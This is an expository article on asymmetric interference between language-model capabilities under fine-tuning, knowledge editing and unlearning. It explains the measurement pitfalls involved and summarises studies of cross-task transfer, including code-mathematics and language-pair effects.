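# Asymmetric interference between capabilities when language models are fine-tuned, edited or made to unlearn

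## What is interference between capabilities, and when is it asymmetric?

Interference between capabilities is the effect that changing one capability of a language model has on its others. A capability is anything a model can do that a test can score, from recalling the capital of France to writing a working program. Developers often change capabilities on purpose, by training a general model further on legal documents, correcting an outdated fact, or trying to remove knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen. The capability they set out to change is the target. Interference can improve or worsen any other capability, and a change for the worse is collateral damage.

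The damage is often uneven. Some capabilities drop sharply while others barely change, and changing capability A can harm capability B several times as much as changing B harms A.

### Parameters, loss, gradient and representation

A large language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Developers run the network on an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, so developers do not write these numbers by hand (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

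The loss is the number that training pushes down. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the loss rises by 0.4, the correct token now gets, on (geometric) average, about two thirds of the probability it had before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats predicting text and compressing it as equivalent. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise describes the loss after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as a measure of how well a model compresses text. Both have a whole model in view, and for interference one overall figure is too coarse. If biology makes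 up 3.7% of the text, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology lifts the overall loss by only about 0.015. Researchers therefore measure loss or test scores subject by subject.

The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A simple training step subtracts a small multiple of each entry from its parameter, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Even a batch of examples only about chemistry has a gradient with nonzero entries throughout the network.

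An internal representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces from its input. Bengio and colleagues describe an image model in which the first layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces. Detecting edges is also useful for recognising houses and cars.

### Ways of changing a trained model

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of data, and in its full form it can move every parameter. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a cheaper form that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer with the frozen weight matrix $\theta_0$ turns an input $x$ into

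$$y = \theta_0 x + BAx,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices that meet in a small dimension $r$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. With $r = 8$, the two additions have 65,536 between them. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the saving in trainable parameters can reach a factor of 10,000.

Freezing the original weights does not fully protect other capabilities, because the product $BA$ is part of the computation for every input, including inputs unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Developers can also merge $BA$ into the original matrix after training.

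Knowledge editing is a small change to the parameters meant to replace one fact with another. Some editors, such as ROME, first locate particular weights and then alter only those. Unlearning is further training, or some other change to the parameters, meant to remove knowledge or a skill. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, write editing and unlearning as a single problem, which is to find new parameters $\theta'$ that minimise

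$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta';Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,L_{\text{pres}}(\theta';Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta',\theta).$$

$Q^+$ holds the prompts whose answers should change, $Q^-$ holds the prompts whose answers should stay the same, and $R$ penalises the size of the update. An edit pulls the answers on $Q^+$ towards the new fact, while unlearning pulls them towards a distribution that favours no particular answer. If no prompt in $Q^-$ exercises a capability, little protects that capability except $R$, which applies to the whole update regardless of what each weight does.

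Sorting prompts into the two sets can be hard even for a single fact. Suppose an edit makes Lyon the capital of France. Luo and colleagues point out that a coherent model should then no longer place the Eiffel Tower in France's capital. A ripple effect is a change in related facts after an edit, whether intended or not.

### Why a change reaches other capabilities

Capabilities interfere mainly because they share weights. A network uses largely the same weights for arithmetic, coding and translation, so an update that changes those weights to improve arithmetic also changes the computation behind coding and translation.

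The idea goes back to work on much smaller networks. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 that contain a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the second, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's abrupt loss catastrophic interference, and the name catastrophic forgetting is now just as common.

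In a second experiment, with lists of paired items, a network trained on both lists together learned both, so lack of capacity did not cause the forgetting. When the network was trained on one list and then the other, the loss for the second list did not penalise forgetting the first. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, and adds that the same sharing lets networks generalise. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) applies this reasoning to unlearning in current language models.

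Interference sometimes helps, as we would expect if sharing makes generalisation possible. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with LoRA on one combination of task and language at a time, then tested them on all the other combinations in a grid of four benchmarks and 11 languages. The net effect was positive. In the terms of their title, the donor is the capability that a developer trains on, and the recipient is the capability whose score changes as a result.

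### Forget, retain and adjacent sets

Research on unlearning distinguishes three sets of data. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety as motives for removing it. The retain set is the data whose influence the developer wants to keep. The adjacent set covers subjects closely related to the forget set, and it deserves its own category because unintended damage tends to be worst there.

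In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, for example, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small language models, of 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article that a topic classifier had labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the training text. The adjacent set covered medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The retain set was everything else, from geography to the remaining sciences. The unlearning methods trained only on the forget and retain sets, so nothing directly protected the models' knowledge of the adjacent subjects.

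Other studies define the retain set differently. *SEPS* (2025) follows earlier benchmarks and builds its retain set from close neighbours of the forget set, which Wybitul and colleagues would probably count as adjacent. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) aims to retain every fact disjoint from the target, which is far too many to list. Low measured damage to the retain set can therefore mean that the model kept its knowledge of the target's close neighbours, or only its knowledge of distant subjects.

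According to the *Survey*, the traditional ideal for unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. A model retrained without any biology would probably be somewhat worse at medicine, so even perfect removal may cause some loss in an adjacent subject.

### The interference matrix

An interference matrix is a table of these effects. Each row is a capability that was changed, each column is a capability that was tested afterwards, and each cell gives the change in score. The numbers below are invented.

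| Capability removed | Arithmetic score | Coding score | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −60 | −20 | −2 |
| Coding | −5 | −60 | −4 |
| Translation | −1 | −4 | −60 |

*Invented example: change in test score, in points, after the removal of one capability.*

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the effect on the target itself. All the other cells are interference.

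**Damage can be unequal along a row.** Suppose removing arithmetic lowers a model's coding score by 20 points and its translation score by 2. A single training run is enough to observe this asymmetry, because it involves only one intervention. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. After further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. The knowledge test alone would not have revealed this harm.

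In the table, removing arithmetic lowers the coding score by 20 points, but removing coding lowers the arithmetic score by only 5. Detecting this **directional asymmetry** requires running both interventions and comparing the two cells that mirror each other across the diagonal. The interventions must also be comparable, as they are here, where each lowers its own target's score by 60 points. If removing coding had lowered the coding score by only 15 points, the 5-point loss in arithmetic would be a third of the effect on the target, the same ratio as 20 to 60, and the asymmetry could simply reflect a weaker intervention. The comparison also assumes that a point on one test is equivalent to a point on the other, which is often doubtful.

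Uneven rows and asymmetric pairs can occur separately. Removing either coding or translation lowers the other by 4 points, so that pair is symmetric even though both rows are uneven. Conversely, if removing arithmetic lowered both other capabilities by 20 points and removing coding lowered both others by 5, those two rows would be even, but the pair of arithmetic and coding would be asymmetric. McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with sums, as French describes it, ran in only one order, ones and then twos. It therefore fills one cell off the diagonal, and testing for directional asymmetry would also require the opposite cell. Dymkiewicz and colleagues filled a whole grid and found the gains strongly asymmetric.

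**Differences between methods applied to the same target.** The table describes one method of removal. Another method might take the same 60 points off arithmetic and cost coding 6 points and translation 5, which would give a different first row for the same model and the same target. Wybitul and colleagues used three methods to remove biology:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set.
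- Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while driving the parameters away from their starting values.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) steers the internal representations of biology text in random directions and anchors those of retain text where they were.

They compared side effects at an equal degree of forgetting, a 0.4 rise in the loss on biology. RMU damaged the retain set on a scale about a hundred times smaller than weight divergence regularisation did. That gap could outweigh the difference between 20 and 5, so showing directional asymmetry requires using the same method in both directions.

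### Removing a dangerous capability and keeping the rest

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Such safeguards are weakest when a model's weights are public, because outsiders can remove them more easily and the developer cannot recall the model. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the weights before release is therefore attractive, provided the model keeps the knowledge of medicine, chemistry and ordinary biology that makes it useful.

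The developer needs the matrix row for the dangerous capability and cannot safely infer it from the column. In the invented table, someone who measured the 5-point loss in arithmetic from removing coding, and assumed the reverse effect was the same size, would not expect removing arithmetic to lower coding by 20 points. The column is also useful because it shows which other interventions raise or lower the dangerous capability. For example, if a customer later fine-tuned the model on harmless chemistry, the developer would want to know whether that restored part of what the unlearning removed.

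Shared parameters explain why damage spreads between capabilities, but because the sharing is mutual, it does not by itself explain why one capability loses more than the other. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that knowledge that appeared often in the training data withstands change better than knowledge that appeared rarely. The second is that specific knowledge depends on general knowledge, so damage spreads more readily from the general to the specific than in the other direction. The third is that representations overlap, which is also called entanglement, and the more internal structure two bodies of knowledge share, the more a change to one damages the other.

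## What can make unequal damage look like an asymmetry when it is not one?

All three explanations assume that the asymmetry is real. But an interference matrix contains only changes in test scores, and two mirrored cells can differ because of how researchers ran the interventions or built the tests, even when the two capabilities affect each other equally.

### Equal strength and room to fall

Two interventions can differ in strength even when they run for the same number of training steps. Suppose 500 steps of an unlearning method take 60 points off arithmetic and 12 off coding, while 500 steps aimed at coding take 30 points off coding and 4 off arithmetic. Dividing the loss in the other skill by the loss in the target gives 0.20 for the first run and 0.13 for the second, but the two losses need not grow in proportion. If the second run continued until coding had also lost 60 points, arithmetic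 might have lost 12, and the asymmetry would be gone. Stopping both runs at the same effect on the target, as Wybitul and colleagues did when they compared methods, is safer, as is repeating the comparison at several strengths.

Scores also differ in how far they can fall or rise. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so a capability that scores 85% has 60 points to lose, while one that scores 35% has only 10. An intervention that eliminated both would appear to hurt the first six times as much. A capability that scores 98% can gain at most 2 points, so any benefit from another capability is hard to detect.

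The difficulty of the questions also affects how much damage a test shows. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any wrong one. The margin is the gap in log-probability between the correct option and the most probable wrong one. If an intervention lowers every margin by 1.5, the model will still correctly answer a question that had a margin of 3, but will get one that had a margin of 1 wrong. The same damage can therefore leave scores on an easy test unchanged while lowering scores on a harder test of the same subject by many points.

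Which capability looks more damaged can also depend on the scale. A fall from 80% to 70% is larger in points than a fall from 20% to 14% (10 against 6), but smaller as a share of the original score (12.5% against 30%). A difference that appears on only one of these scales is weak evidence of asymmetric interference.

Thede and colleagues use the relative scale because CapTrack combines 28 benchmarks with different units. They call a loss of 10% to 20% major and a larger one catastrophic, so the two falls above would be in different categories. Across seven models adapted to law or medicine, the damage was very uneven. After fine-tuning on legal instructions and answers, robustness across languages fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models, while Gemma models lost 39.3% on a measure of verbosity. Shorter answers may suit some users, and they caution that not every change is harmful. A percentage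 of the raw score also does not account for guessing. On a yes-or-no test such as BoolQ, one of the 28, a model that dropped from 80% to the 50% expected from guessing would show a loss of only 37.5%, although it had lost all the ability the test can detect.

### When the harder task fails first

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with brain injuries. When an injury impairs one task and spares another, which is called a single dissociation, the two tasks may still rely on the same parts of the brain. A system working at half capacity may be good enough for the easier task but too weak for the harder one, just as many people who can walk normally can hardly run, although running uses the same parts of the body. Chater and Ganis (1991) set out this objection to inferring separate systems from a single dissociation, which Tim Shallice had discussed in 1988 under the name of resource artefacts.

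Directional asymmetry produces the same pattern of results as a single dissociation. Removing arithmetic harms both arithmetic and coding, while removing coding harms coding and largely spares arithmetic. A fragile coding test would also produce this pattern. In the invented matrix, removing translation lowered the coding score by 4 points and the arithmetic score by 1, the same ratio as the drops of 20 and 5 points that seemed to show an asymmetry. Unless translation shares more with coding than with arithmetic, the simplest explanation is that the coding score falls four times as easily as the arithmetic score, whatever the cause. A useful control is therefore to disturb the model without targeting either capability, for example by adding a little random noise to the weights, and measure how far each score falls.

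Neuropsychologists responded by looking for double dissociations, in which one injury impairs task A and spares B, and another does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. Individual patients can fit this pattern less neatly. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* examines 30 patients with damage to a fibre tract connecting language areas. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words mostly fell together, with a correlation of 0.73. Yet one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated all the words. A shortage of one shared resource cannot explain both patients, because the more demanding task should fail first in each.

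In a language model, a double dissociation would likewise rule out one score simply being more fragile. If the two interventions are removing coding and removing arithmetic, it would also count against a directional asymmetry, because removing either skill would barely affect the other.

A double dissociation would not show that the model has separate modules for the two capabilities. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Damage to the small part that only one task uses could still impair that task and spare the other. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial older literature in which double dissociations arise without separable components in connectionist networks, the predecessors of today's models. Researchers who study models have one advantage over clinicians, because they can run every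 intervention on an identical copy, whereas two patients already differed before their injuries.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right both before and after fine-tuning, but 120 answers changed from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. Average accuracy is unchanged, but a user who relied on one of the answers that became wrong is worse off.

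In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted both the answers that changed from right to wrong and those that changed from wrong to right. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair taken before and after a stage of training, on about 100 subtests. They reason that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

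Some flips are only luck. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, then an accuracy of $a$ includes a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of lucky guesses. The expected share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

In the example, this is $0.4/3 \times 0.4$, or 5.3%, which leaves 6.7% of the questions forgotten beyond what chance would explain. For a fall from 80% to 70% with 10% raw forgetting, the paper reports a corrected figure of about 6%, but its formula gives 8%. The models also sample their answers with some randomness, so Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times. A stricter count, using only questions on which pairs of runs agreed, produced similar results.

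The table shows their corrected figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests.

| Subject group | Known before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Lost share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 79.1 | 25.3 | 3.9 | 32% |
| Liberal arts | 64.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 12% |
| Mathematics, written answers | 3.7 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 43% |
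| All tests | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 20% |

*Percentages of questions, corrected for guessing, from Harmon and colleagues. The last column divides the third by the second.*

Overall the model gained slightly more than it lost, so the average barely changed, although about 22% of the answers had changed beyond chance. Which subject appears more damaged also depends on the scale. Liberal arts lost almost five times as many points as written mathematics, but mathematics lost more than three times as large a share of what the model had known. Culture stands out on both scales, though it has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

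The correction still leaves a bias from guessing. A model that knew every answer and then forgot them all would still guess half the answers right on yes-or-no questions and a quarter on questions with four options. Its measured forgetting would be 50% on the first test and 75% on the second, so equal losses could look unequal just because the tests offer different numbers of options.

Harmon and colleagues found larger losses after training on narrow data. OpenMath2, trained on mathematical problems, lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%. Such losses don't always mean that a model has lost knowledge. Some models specialised in code put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them. When Harmon and colleagues showed base models a few worked examples first, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared.

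### Suppression and erasure

A model can stop using knowledge long before losing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the models could forget. The grammar expands a single symbol through four levels of rules into a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. The researchers trained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

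They tracked how often the model still generated a deleted expansion, and whether its internal representation stayed the same when they replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted synonym. The rate at which it generated deleted expansions fell from about half to nearly zero early in training. The representations stayed almost unchanged, and the model could still use deleted expansions in its input to predict what came next. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

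The two processes also respond differently to the step size $\eta$ (the learning rate):

$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erasure}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

The training data push steadily against the deleted expansions, so $t$ steps move a weight by about $\eta t$. The push on the representations keeps changing direction, like noise, so $t$ steps move a weight by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. A learning rate ten times smaller therefore delays suppression tenfold and erasure a hundredfold. Luo, Lee and colleagues tested three learning rates, and the results matched both predictions. When they pulled the weights back towards their original values strongly enough, suppression continued as before but the representations survived.

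Suppression took longer at higher levels, with a timescale that grew as $m^{\ell/2}$, where $m$ is the number of expansions kept and $\ell$ is the level of the rule, counted from the bottom. With three expansions kept, the top level took about five times as long as the lowest. A measurement halfway through would have shown a large difference between levels, but further training removed that difference.

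The pattern also appeared when Luo, Lee and colleagues trained a model of about 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. A model taken from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately when French returned to the training data. For models taken from step 1,000 or later, recovery took almost as long as teaching French to a model that had never seen it. The evidence from larger models is weaker. When Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were fine-tuned to use one style of code formatting, the loss of the other style in their output came before the damage to their representations only in some cases.

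Two interventions that lower their targets' scores equally may not be equally strong. Each might take 60 points off its target, but one may only have suppressed the capability while the other, which ran much longer, has started to erase it. The longer run has also had more time to disturb other capabilities. A fair comparison should therefore test how quickly each capability returns with retraining. The form of the test also matters, because a model may stop writing an answer but still give it a high probability.

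### The choice of reference model

Damage is always a difference from some other model. Harmon and colleagues and Thede and colleagues compare each model with its own earlier version, which is the natural choice for a developer who wants to know what users will lose. The other reference is the retrained model that unlearning research treats as its ideal. The two can disagree about whether an asymmetry exists, as in this invented case:

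| Subject removed | Subject tested | Original model | Retrained without the subject | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Medicine | 70 | 62 | 58 |
| Medicine | Biology | 70 | 69 | 65 |

*Invented example: test scores in per cent.*

Compared with the original model, removing biology lowers the medicine score by 12 points, and removing medicine lowers the biology score by 5. Compared with models retrained without the removed subject, the damage is 4 points in both directions. The 12-to-5 asymmetry is real for a doctor who uses the model, but it comes from how much medicine depends on biological text, and a better unlearning method could not be expected to remove it. Showing that the method itself does more damage in one direction requires a comparison with the retrained models. Retraining a large model for every target takes a lot of compute, so this comparison is mostly practical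 with small models.

Luo, Lee and colleagues made such a comparison with a model trained only on English. By the end of the English fine-tuning, the bilingual model gained almost as little from a coherent French context as the English-only model did. Yet the English-only model learned French faster than an untrained network did. A model that has never seen the forget set may therefore learn it faster than an untrained network would, because what it learned from the remaining data also applies to the removed subject.

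## Does fine-tuning on one task change other tasks equally in both directions?

The effects of two tasks on each other are usually unequal, although the evidence is better for unequal gains than for unequal damage. In the broadest test, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used nine instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned on one combination of task and language at a time, with three random seeds. The 44 combinations came from four benchmarks, each in 11 languages. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Global-MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects).

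Scores on the other combinations rose by 0.89 points on average. Training on the same task in another language helped most, raising scores by 1.25 points on average, though 7.1% of them fell by a point or more, the study's threshold for harm. Training on a different task in the same language raised scores by 0.81 points on average and harmed 11.4% of them. When both task and language differed, the average gain was 0.78 points and 9.5% of scores were harmed.

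A one-point fall is a low threshold for harm, because on a 400-question test it is just four answers. If training changed 5% of the answers at random, equally often for better and for worse, the score from a single run would typically move by about 1.1 points. Averaging over three seeds reduces this noise, but some of the cells counted as harmed probably crossed the threshold by chance. Task averages are more reliable because each combines nine models and 11 languages.

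| Fine-tuned on | Global-MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | – | +0.09 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | – | +0.36 | −0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | +0.24 | – | −0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | +1.24 | −0.43 | – |

*Mean change in score, in percentage points, when the language stays the same, from Dymkiewicz and colleagues.*

Training on ARC-Challenge raised the Global-MMLU score by 3.09 points, while training on Global-MMLU raised the ARC-Challenge score by 0.14. Training on TruthfulQA raised the HellaSwag score by 1.24 points, while training on HellaSwag lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.15. The effects between ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag were close to symmetric, at 0.24 and 0.36 points.

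Transfer between languages is also uneven. With the task held fixed, training in Portuguese raised Spanish scores by an average of 2.99 points, while training in Spanish raised Portuguese scores by 1.50. Training in Bengali raised Spanish scores by an average of 1.46 points, while training in Spanish raised Bengali scores by 0.60.

### How much of the asymmetry belongs to the test?

A simple model separates the possible reasons for a gap between two mirrored cells. Write the effect of training on A on the score for B as

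$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \mu + d_A + r_B + w_{AB},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $d_A$ is how much training on A helps other tasks in general, $r_B$ is how readily the score for B rises whatever the training, and $w_{AB}$ is whatever is particular to the pair. The gap is then

$$\Delta_{A\to B}-\Delta_{B\to A} = (d_A-d_B)+(r_B-r_A)+(w_{AB}-w_{BA}).$$

The term $r_B-r_A$ is the fragile-test problem again, with gains in place of losses.

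In the grid, the effects of fine-tuning seem to depend more on the target (the task and language tested) than on the source (the task and language trained on) or the model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues estimated that the target accounted for 41% of the variation in the effects, the source for 10% and the model for 9%, with 40% left over. For different tasks in the same language, the target accounted for 49% and the source for only 2%.

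The task table gives a rough check. Global-MMLU rose by 2.78 points on average across its three donors, and ARC-Challenge by 0.02. Subtracting each test's average shrinks the gap between the two directions of transfer from 2.95 points to about 0.2. For TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, the gap shrinks less, from 1.39 points to about 0.8.

The study describes Global-MMLU as a task that improves with training on any of the others but does almost nothing to improve them. The table clearly shows the first part, though the reason is unclear. Global-MMLU gained only 0.69 points from training on its own questions in another language, and 21.5% of those cells were harmed, so other tasks helped it more than its own questions did. The evidence for the second part is weaker. A task's donor score averages its effects on the other three tests, so Global-MMLU's score leaves out Global-MMLU, the one test that rises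 easily. When that test is left out for the other tasks too, ARC-Challenge's donor score falls from 1.11 to about 0.12 and HellaSwag's from 0.92 to about 0.11, not far above Global-MMLU's 0.03.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues call TruthfulQA the strongest donor and the most fragile recipient. It remains the strongest donor without the Global-MMLU column, at about 0.4, almost entirely because of its effect on HellaSwag. But in training, the loss for TruthfulQA covered the whole text of the question and answer, while for the other three tasks it covered only the answer, a single letter. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of TruthfulQA's strength as a donor. "Fragile" seems too strong, since training on other tasks lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.10 points on average, and training on TruthfulQA in another language raised it by 3.91 points.

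The training sets had only 300 examples per language, or 215 for Global-MMLU, with a tenth of each held out for validation. The effects might grow or change sign with more data. In a smaller set of runs, raising the LoRA rank $r$ from 8 to 128 increased the mean gain from 0.49 to 0.92 points, but it also increased the harm rate from 3.8% to 18.8%.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced strongly correlated effects on the same subset (a correlation of 0.83), but scores moved in the same direction under both methods in only about 67% of cells. If each method independently raised 60% of the scores, the directions would match 52% of the time. Large effects are thus fairly robust to the method, but the sign of a small effect is of little use to a developer. The recipients that gained most from a given donor also differed between models, with median rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.13.

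### Opposite signs

A difference in which training on A helps B but training on B hurts A is harder to dismiss, because rescaling the scores cannot turn a loss into a gain. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, looked for such pairs in a setting with larger effects. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, so that the task changed while the subject matter stayed similar. In each run, they trained a model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among one to six of the types, and tested it on types left out of training.

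They then fitted a linear model to the accuracy on each target $T$ after training on a set of sources $M$:

$$y_T(M)=\mu_T+\sum_S \beta_{S\to T}\,z_S+\varepsilon,$$

where $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ was in the mixture and 0 otherwise. From each $\beta_{S\to T}$ they subtracted the average over all sources for that target. The result is the change in accuracy when $S$ replaces an average source, and the subtraction removes the general readiness of a target to improve, the $r_B$ of the earlier equation.

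| Task A | Task B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Causal explanations | Critiques of methods | +3.11 | −2.37 |
| Definitions | Causal explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 |
| Multi-hop questions | Causal explanations | +10.71 | +2.55 |
| Critiques of methods | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |

*Selected pairs for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points relative to an average source, from Siboni and Rostami. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts.*

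The two directions differed clearly in 14 of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and in 13 on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Chance alone would produce one or two on each model. In three pairs on Qwen and four on Mistral, the effects had opposite signs, and each direction's confidence interval excluded zero.

"Hurts" here means that a source does worse than an average source, not necessarily that it damages the original model. Adding the average source's effect back in leaves two of Qwen's three reversals. In the third pair, critiques neither help nor hurt causal explanations. The losses in the last row of the table, 9.72 and 3.85 points, differ in size but are each about a third of the average score, because accuracy across the mixtures averaged about 27% on multi-hop questions and 11% on critiques. The fourth row remains asymmetric on this relative scale, because both of its targets averaged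 between 27% and 29%.

The pattern held across models far better than in the grid of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, probably in large part because the training sets and effects were larger. Estimates for the three reasoning tasks correlated at 0.88 between Qwen and Mistral, and at 0.76 to 0.92 between Qwen3-32B and four smaller versions. Siboni and Rostami also tested the estimates on new runs. For multi-hop questions, they predicted that dropping critiques and two other types from the full mixture would add 9.9 points, and it added 11.9.

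On a second corpus, of cancer research abstracts, only nine pairs differed clearly by direction and none reversed, though the test set was a tenth the size. The scoring is also weak, because a program counted an open answer as correct if it was similar enough to one written by GPT-5-mini. A source that taught the expected style could therefore look like one that taught the skill.

### What carries over between tasks

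In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on math problems helps more with problems on the same topic or with problems solved by the same method. They used four groups of problems, defined by topic (probability or combinatorics) and method (finding an invariant, which is a quantity that stays constant through a process, or counting the same collection in two ways). They fine-tuned five base models on 450 worked solutions from one group and tested them on the others.

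Training on problems that shared the target's method but not its topic beat training on problems that shared its topic but not its method by 10.8 points on average. In a second set of problems, from number theory and geometry, the advantage was 14.3 points. Same-method training did better for all 40 pairs of model and target across the two sets, even though problems within a topic were worded more alike. Each group of problems was used equally often as the same-method and the same-topic source, so a group of unusually good examples could not produce the overall advantage by itself.

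Qwen3-4B, trained with one recipe, showed a strongly asymmetric gain between one pair of tasks and nearly equal losses between another. Training on invariants in probability raised its score on invariants in combinatorics by 22.0 points, from 28.8% to 50.8%. Training on invariants in combinatorics raised its score on invariants in probability by only 8.9 points, from a similar starting score of 28.4%. All five models showed a gap in the same direction. Training on double counting in combinatorics lowered Qwen's score on the combinatorics invariants by 5.9 points, so those problems were not simply easy to improve. Training on the combinatorics invariants lowered its double-counting score by 6.0 points.

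Other hidden features of the training data carry over as well. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset at a time, with 10,000 examples from each. Training on code raised the model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by 9.4 points, while training on Goat, a dataset of plain arithmetic, raised it by 3.6. The researchers point to answer length as an explanation, because GSM8K solutions are similar in length to code and Goat's answers are much shorter.

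Some of the largest losses look like changes in how the model answers. After training on PAWS, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy in judging the sentiment of product reviews fell from 63.55% to 12.10%, while training on the reviews raised accuracy on PAWS by 9.25 points. The asymmetry in scores is extreme, but 12% is far below what random guessing among positive, neutral and negative would give, so the model was probably favouring a wrong label or giving none of the three.

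### Code and mathematics

Code and mathematics are the pair of tasks that several studies have tested, or tried to test, in both directions. Krishna and colleagues found that training on code raised the mathematics score by 9.4 points, while training on mathematics lowered the code score by 1.05 points. Weak mathematics training cannot explain the difference, because training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 35 points, while training on code raised the code score by only 8.

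Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained four separate versions of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one domain. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +23.7 | +5.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
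| Code | +16.4 | +23.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Question answering | +12.1 | +2.5 | +2.7 | −0.7 |
| Creative writing | −3.4 | −1.4 | −0.1 | +3.8 |

*Change in score from the original model, in points, calculated from the scores in Ding and colleagues.*

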